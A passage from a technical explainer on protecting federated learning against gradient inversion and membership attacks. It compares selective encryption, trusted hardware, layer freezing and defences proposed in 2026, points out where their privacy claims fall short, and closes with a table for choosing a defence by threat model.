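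Dividing noise to protect particular layers serves no purpose here, because the operator cannot see any update. Users instead have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reads the published code. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels, ways to infer protected data from signs such as timing or memory use. They therefore run their aggregation protocol inside protected hardware, so that a leak from the hardware alone does not expose anyone's data. The Gboard system has trained only models of up to 10 million parameters, far smaller than the language models in the text attacks.

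### Encrypting only the sensitive parameters

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and Phong and colleagues proposed using it for model updates in 2017. If all participants share the decryption key, any one of them who obtains another's encrypted update can read it. *HADES* (2026) describes an earlier system, POSEIDON, that splits the key so that all participants must cooperate to decrypt anything.

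Encryption takes far more computation and bandwidth than masking. In *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, Kun (2026) writes that this overhead is falling quickly, though the article is about running trained models, not training them. FedML-HE and MaskCrypt reduce the overhead by encrypting only a selected part of each update.

Li, Yan and Liu (2025), in *SelectiveShield*, combine this with noise:

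1. Each participant squares its gradient entries, as an estimate of Fisher information, and rescales them within each layer. It marks the entries above a threshold as sensitive.
2. The participants compare their lists. They encrypt the parameters that enough of them marked.
3. Each keeps the other parameters on its own list at home and never sends them.
4. It clips the remaining parameters and adds noise.
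5. One server adds up the updates. A second, trusted server holds the key and decrypts only the sum.

With ε = 1 for the noisy part, the best version reached 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.1% for FedML-HE, 56.6% for MaskCrypt and 53.8% for adding noise to the whole update.

Li and colleagues also switched off the noise to see how well the other two protections work alone. Their attack tried to tell which labels were in the participant's data, and 1.0 is a perfect score:

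| Parameters encrypted | Parameters kept at home | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| 28.64% | 13.19% | 0.4 |
| 4.89% | 0.98% | 0.4 |
| 2.28% | 1.00% | 0.9 |
| 0.45% | 0.27% | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Encrypting 2.28% of the parameters barely slowed the attack, but encrypting only the last layer might have stopped it. Label attacks mainly use that layer's gradient, and in the CIFAR-10 network the layer has 2,570 of about 1.07 million parameters, or 0.24%. Squared gradients identify the parameters that most affect the model's error, which are not necessarily the ones an attacker needs.

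The selection also leaks information, because the participants derive the lists in step 2 from private gradients and exchange them without noise. In a language model whose embedding gradient is non-zero only for words in the text, a list of its largest entries would be close to a list of those words. The ε of 1 does not cover the shared model either, because the decrypted sum goes into it without noise. The scheme therefore protects mainly against the aggregating server, provided that this server doesn't collude with the one that holds the key.

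Encrypting most of a model's parameters can still leave enough exposed to leak training data. If a participant encrypted 90% of that CIFAR-10 network, the server would still see about 107,000 gradient entries, 35 times the number of pixel values in the image. In BERT, an attacker needed only 0.54% of the parameters to recover much of a short sentence.

### Protecting or withholding chosen layers

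Phones also have protected hardware, but its small memory limits what can run there. DarkneTZ (2020) runs only some layers inside it, typically the last ones, which reveal the most about whether a record was in the training data. PPFL (2021) trains one layer at a time in the protected area until it stops improving, then freezes it and moves to the next. The server combines the updates in its own protected hardware, so PPFL hides every layer's update, but training is slower.

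Hiding the last layers on the phone protects them from other software there and from a curious owner, but not from the server unless the phone also encrypts their updates. Even then, the server has the remaining layers. In the membership attack by Nasr and colleagues, the second-to-last layer's gradient worked almost as well as the last layer's. However, computing a candidate record's gradient at a layer requires the weights above it, so a server without those weights would have to guess them or train a substitute.

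Withholding the classifier does not stop attacks on layers near the input, such as *DAGER* or dividing weight gradients by bias gradients, because they do not need the upper layers.

Freezing the *first* layers blocks them more directly, because a participant sends nothing for a frozen layer. If the first layer of the digit classifier from the first section is trained on public data and then frozen, the server can no longer recover the pixels by division, only the 200 features that the layer produces. That layer also holds most of the weights, so with the same noise per weight, the total length of the noise drops from about 2,160 to 995. The remaining layers share the whole budget.

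Freezing is thus the extreme case of giving a leaky layer a small share of the privacy budget, except that the layer keeps its pretrained weights instead of accumulating noise. However, the features can still reveal a lot, as the attacks on BERT without its embedding gradient showed. A malicious server that supplies the frozen layers can also set them to pass the data straight through, as Sami and colleagues did.

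### Defences proposed in late 2026

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, change the direction of the noise instead of how it is divided among layers. Their method, NODE, draws random noise, removes the component along the gradient, and scales the rest so that the noisy gradient always has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the true one. The noise is then 4.9 times as long as the gradient but cancels none of it, because the two are perpendicular.

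They tested defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 whose sigmoid units make attacks easier. The last column shows how similar the reconstructions were to the originals (SSIM) under CI-Net, the strongest of their five attacks on the undefended model:

| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM under CI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.987 |
| Dropping 90% of gradient entries | 89.66% | 0.851 |
| Soteria | 89.20% | 0.412 |
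| OUTPOST | 61.68% | 0.940 |
| Gaussian noise (σ = 0.004) | 85.06% | 0.293 |
| NODE | 90.30% | 0.242 |

Tests with weaker attacks would have made several of these defences look safe. Dropping entries and OUTPOST both held SSIM below 0.04 against the three older attacks. OUTPOST's accuracy is far below what its designers reported.

NODE works well against image reconstruction, but Ren and Zhang's claim that it matches the privacy budget of ordinary noisy training does not hold. They assume that no record's gradient is longer than a fixed multiple of the average gradient. Even if that is true, the fixed angle between the update and the true gradient breaks the guarantee. An attacker with a shortlist of candidate records can compute each one's gradient and look for the one whose cosine with the update is exactly 0.2. If the update comes from one record, this identifies it with near certainty.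 The server can also calculate the true gradient's length, which is exactly a fifth of the update's.

*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents HyperFL++, in which participants withhold most of the model. Each participant keeps its classifier and a list of 128 numbers private. A second network, the *hypernetwork*, turns those numbers into the weights of the layers below the classifier, and the participant sends only the hypernetwork's parameters. On CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, HyperFL++ reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for ordinary FedAvg and 29.1% for FedAvg with noise at ε = 4. The participants also sent about a fifth fewer numbers per round.

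Against an honest-but-curious server, SSIM fell from 0.64 to 0.28, about the same as with noise. But Guo and colleagues tested only one attack, on 50 images, each alone in its batch. They argue that the design breaks the direct connection between the data and what the participant sends. By the chain rule, though, the hypernetwork's gradient is computed from the ordinary gradient. Its 84,556 entries, 27 for every pixel value, are weighted sums of ordinary gradient entries. An attacker still has to guess the classifier and the private numbers, which is hard, but nobody has proved it impossible, and HyperFL++ has no ε.

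Two proposals from October 2026 use encryption. *HE-OFT* (2026) fine-tunes a model under homomorphic encryption in a single round, which avoids repeating the encryption overhead hundreds of times. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) combines encryption with noise, which is needed anyway if outsiders will see the finished model.

### Choosing a defence

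The choice depends first on whom the participants trust, and then on how many of them there are.

| Attacker | Participants | Computing power | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants or users of the model | Any number | Any | A trusted server adds noise to the sum |
| Honest-but-curious server | Hundreds of phones or more | Low | Secure aggregation, with part of the noise from each phone |
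| Malicious server | Very many phones | Low on phones, high on the server | Training and noise in protected hardware, with published code |
| Honest-but-curious server | A few institutions | High | Masks or encryption, with each institution adding part of the noise |
| Malicious server | A few institutions | Enough to clip each record's gradient | Each institution adds all the noise for its own records |

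Secure aggregation reduces noise more when there are more participants. If each of $n$ participants has to add the full noise for its own records, the sum has $\sqrt{n}$ times as much noise as when they split the noise among themselves. This factor is 1.7 for three hospitals and 81 for the 6,500 phones in a typical Gboard round.

Local noise is a poor choice for phones, even at Google's scale. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google used a method based on local differential privacy to find new words for Gboard, then replaced it with analysis in protected hardware.

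A few hospitals training a model together can reasonably add noise locally if none of them trusts the server, the hardware or the other hospitals to do their part. Each hospital needs thousands of patients, so that the signal accumulates across them before the noise is added, and the privacy guarantee should cover each patient, not just a single scan. The hospitals should first freeze every layer they can take from a public model, since those layers need no privacy budget.

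It makes sense to divide the budget among the remaining layers only after that. The shares should favour accuracy unless the total ε is too large to stop a known attack on particular layers, or those layers reveal a sensitive attribute.
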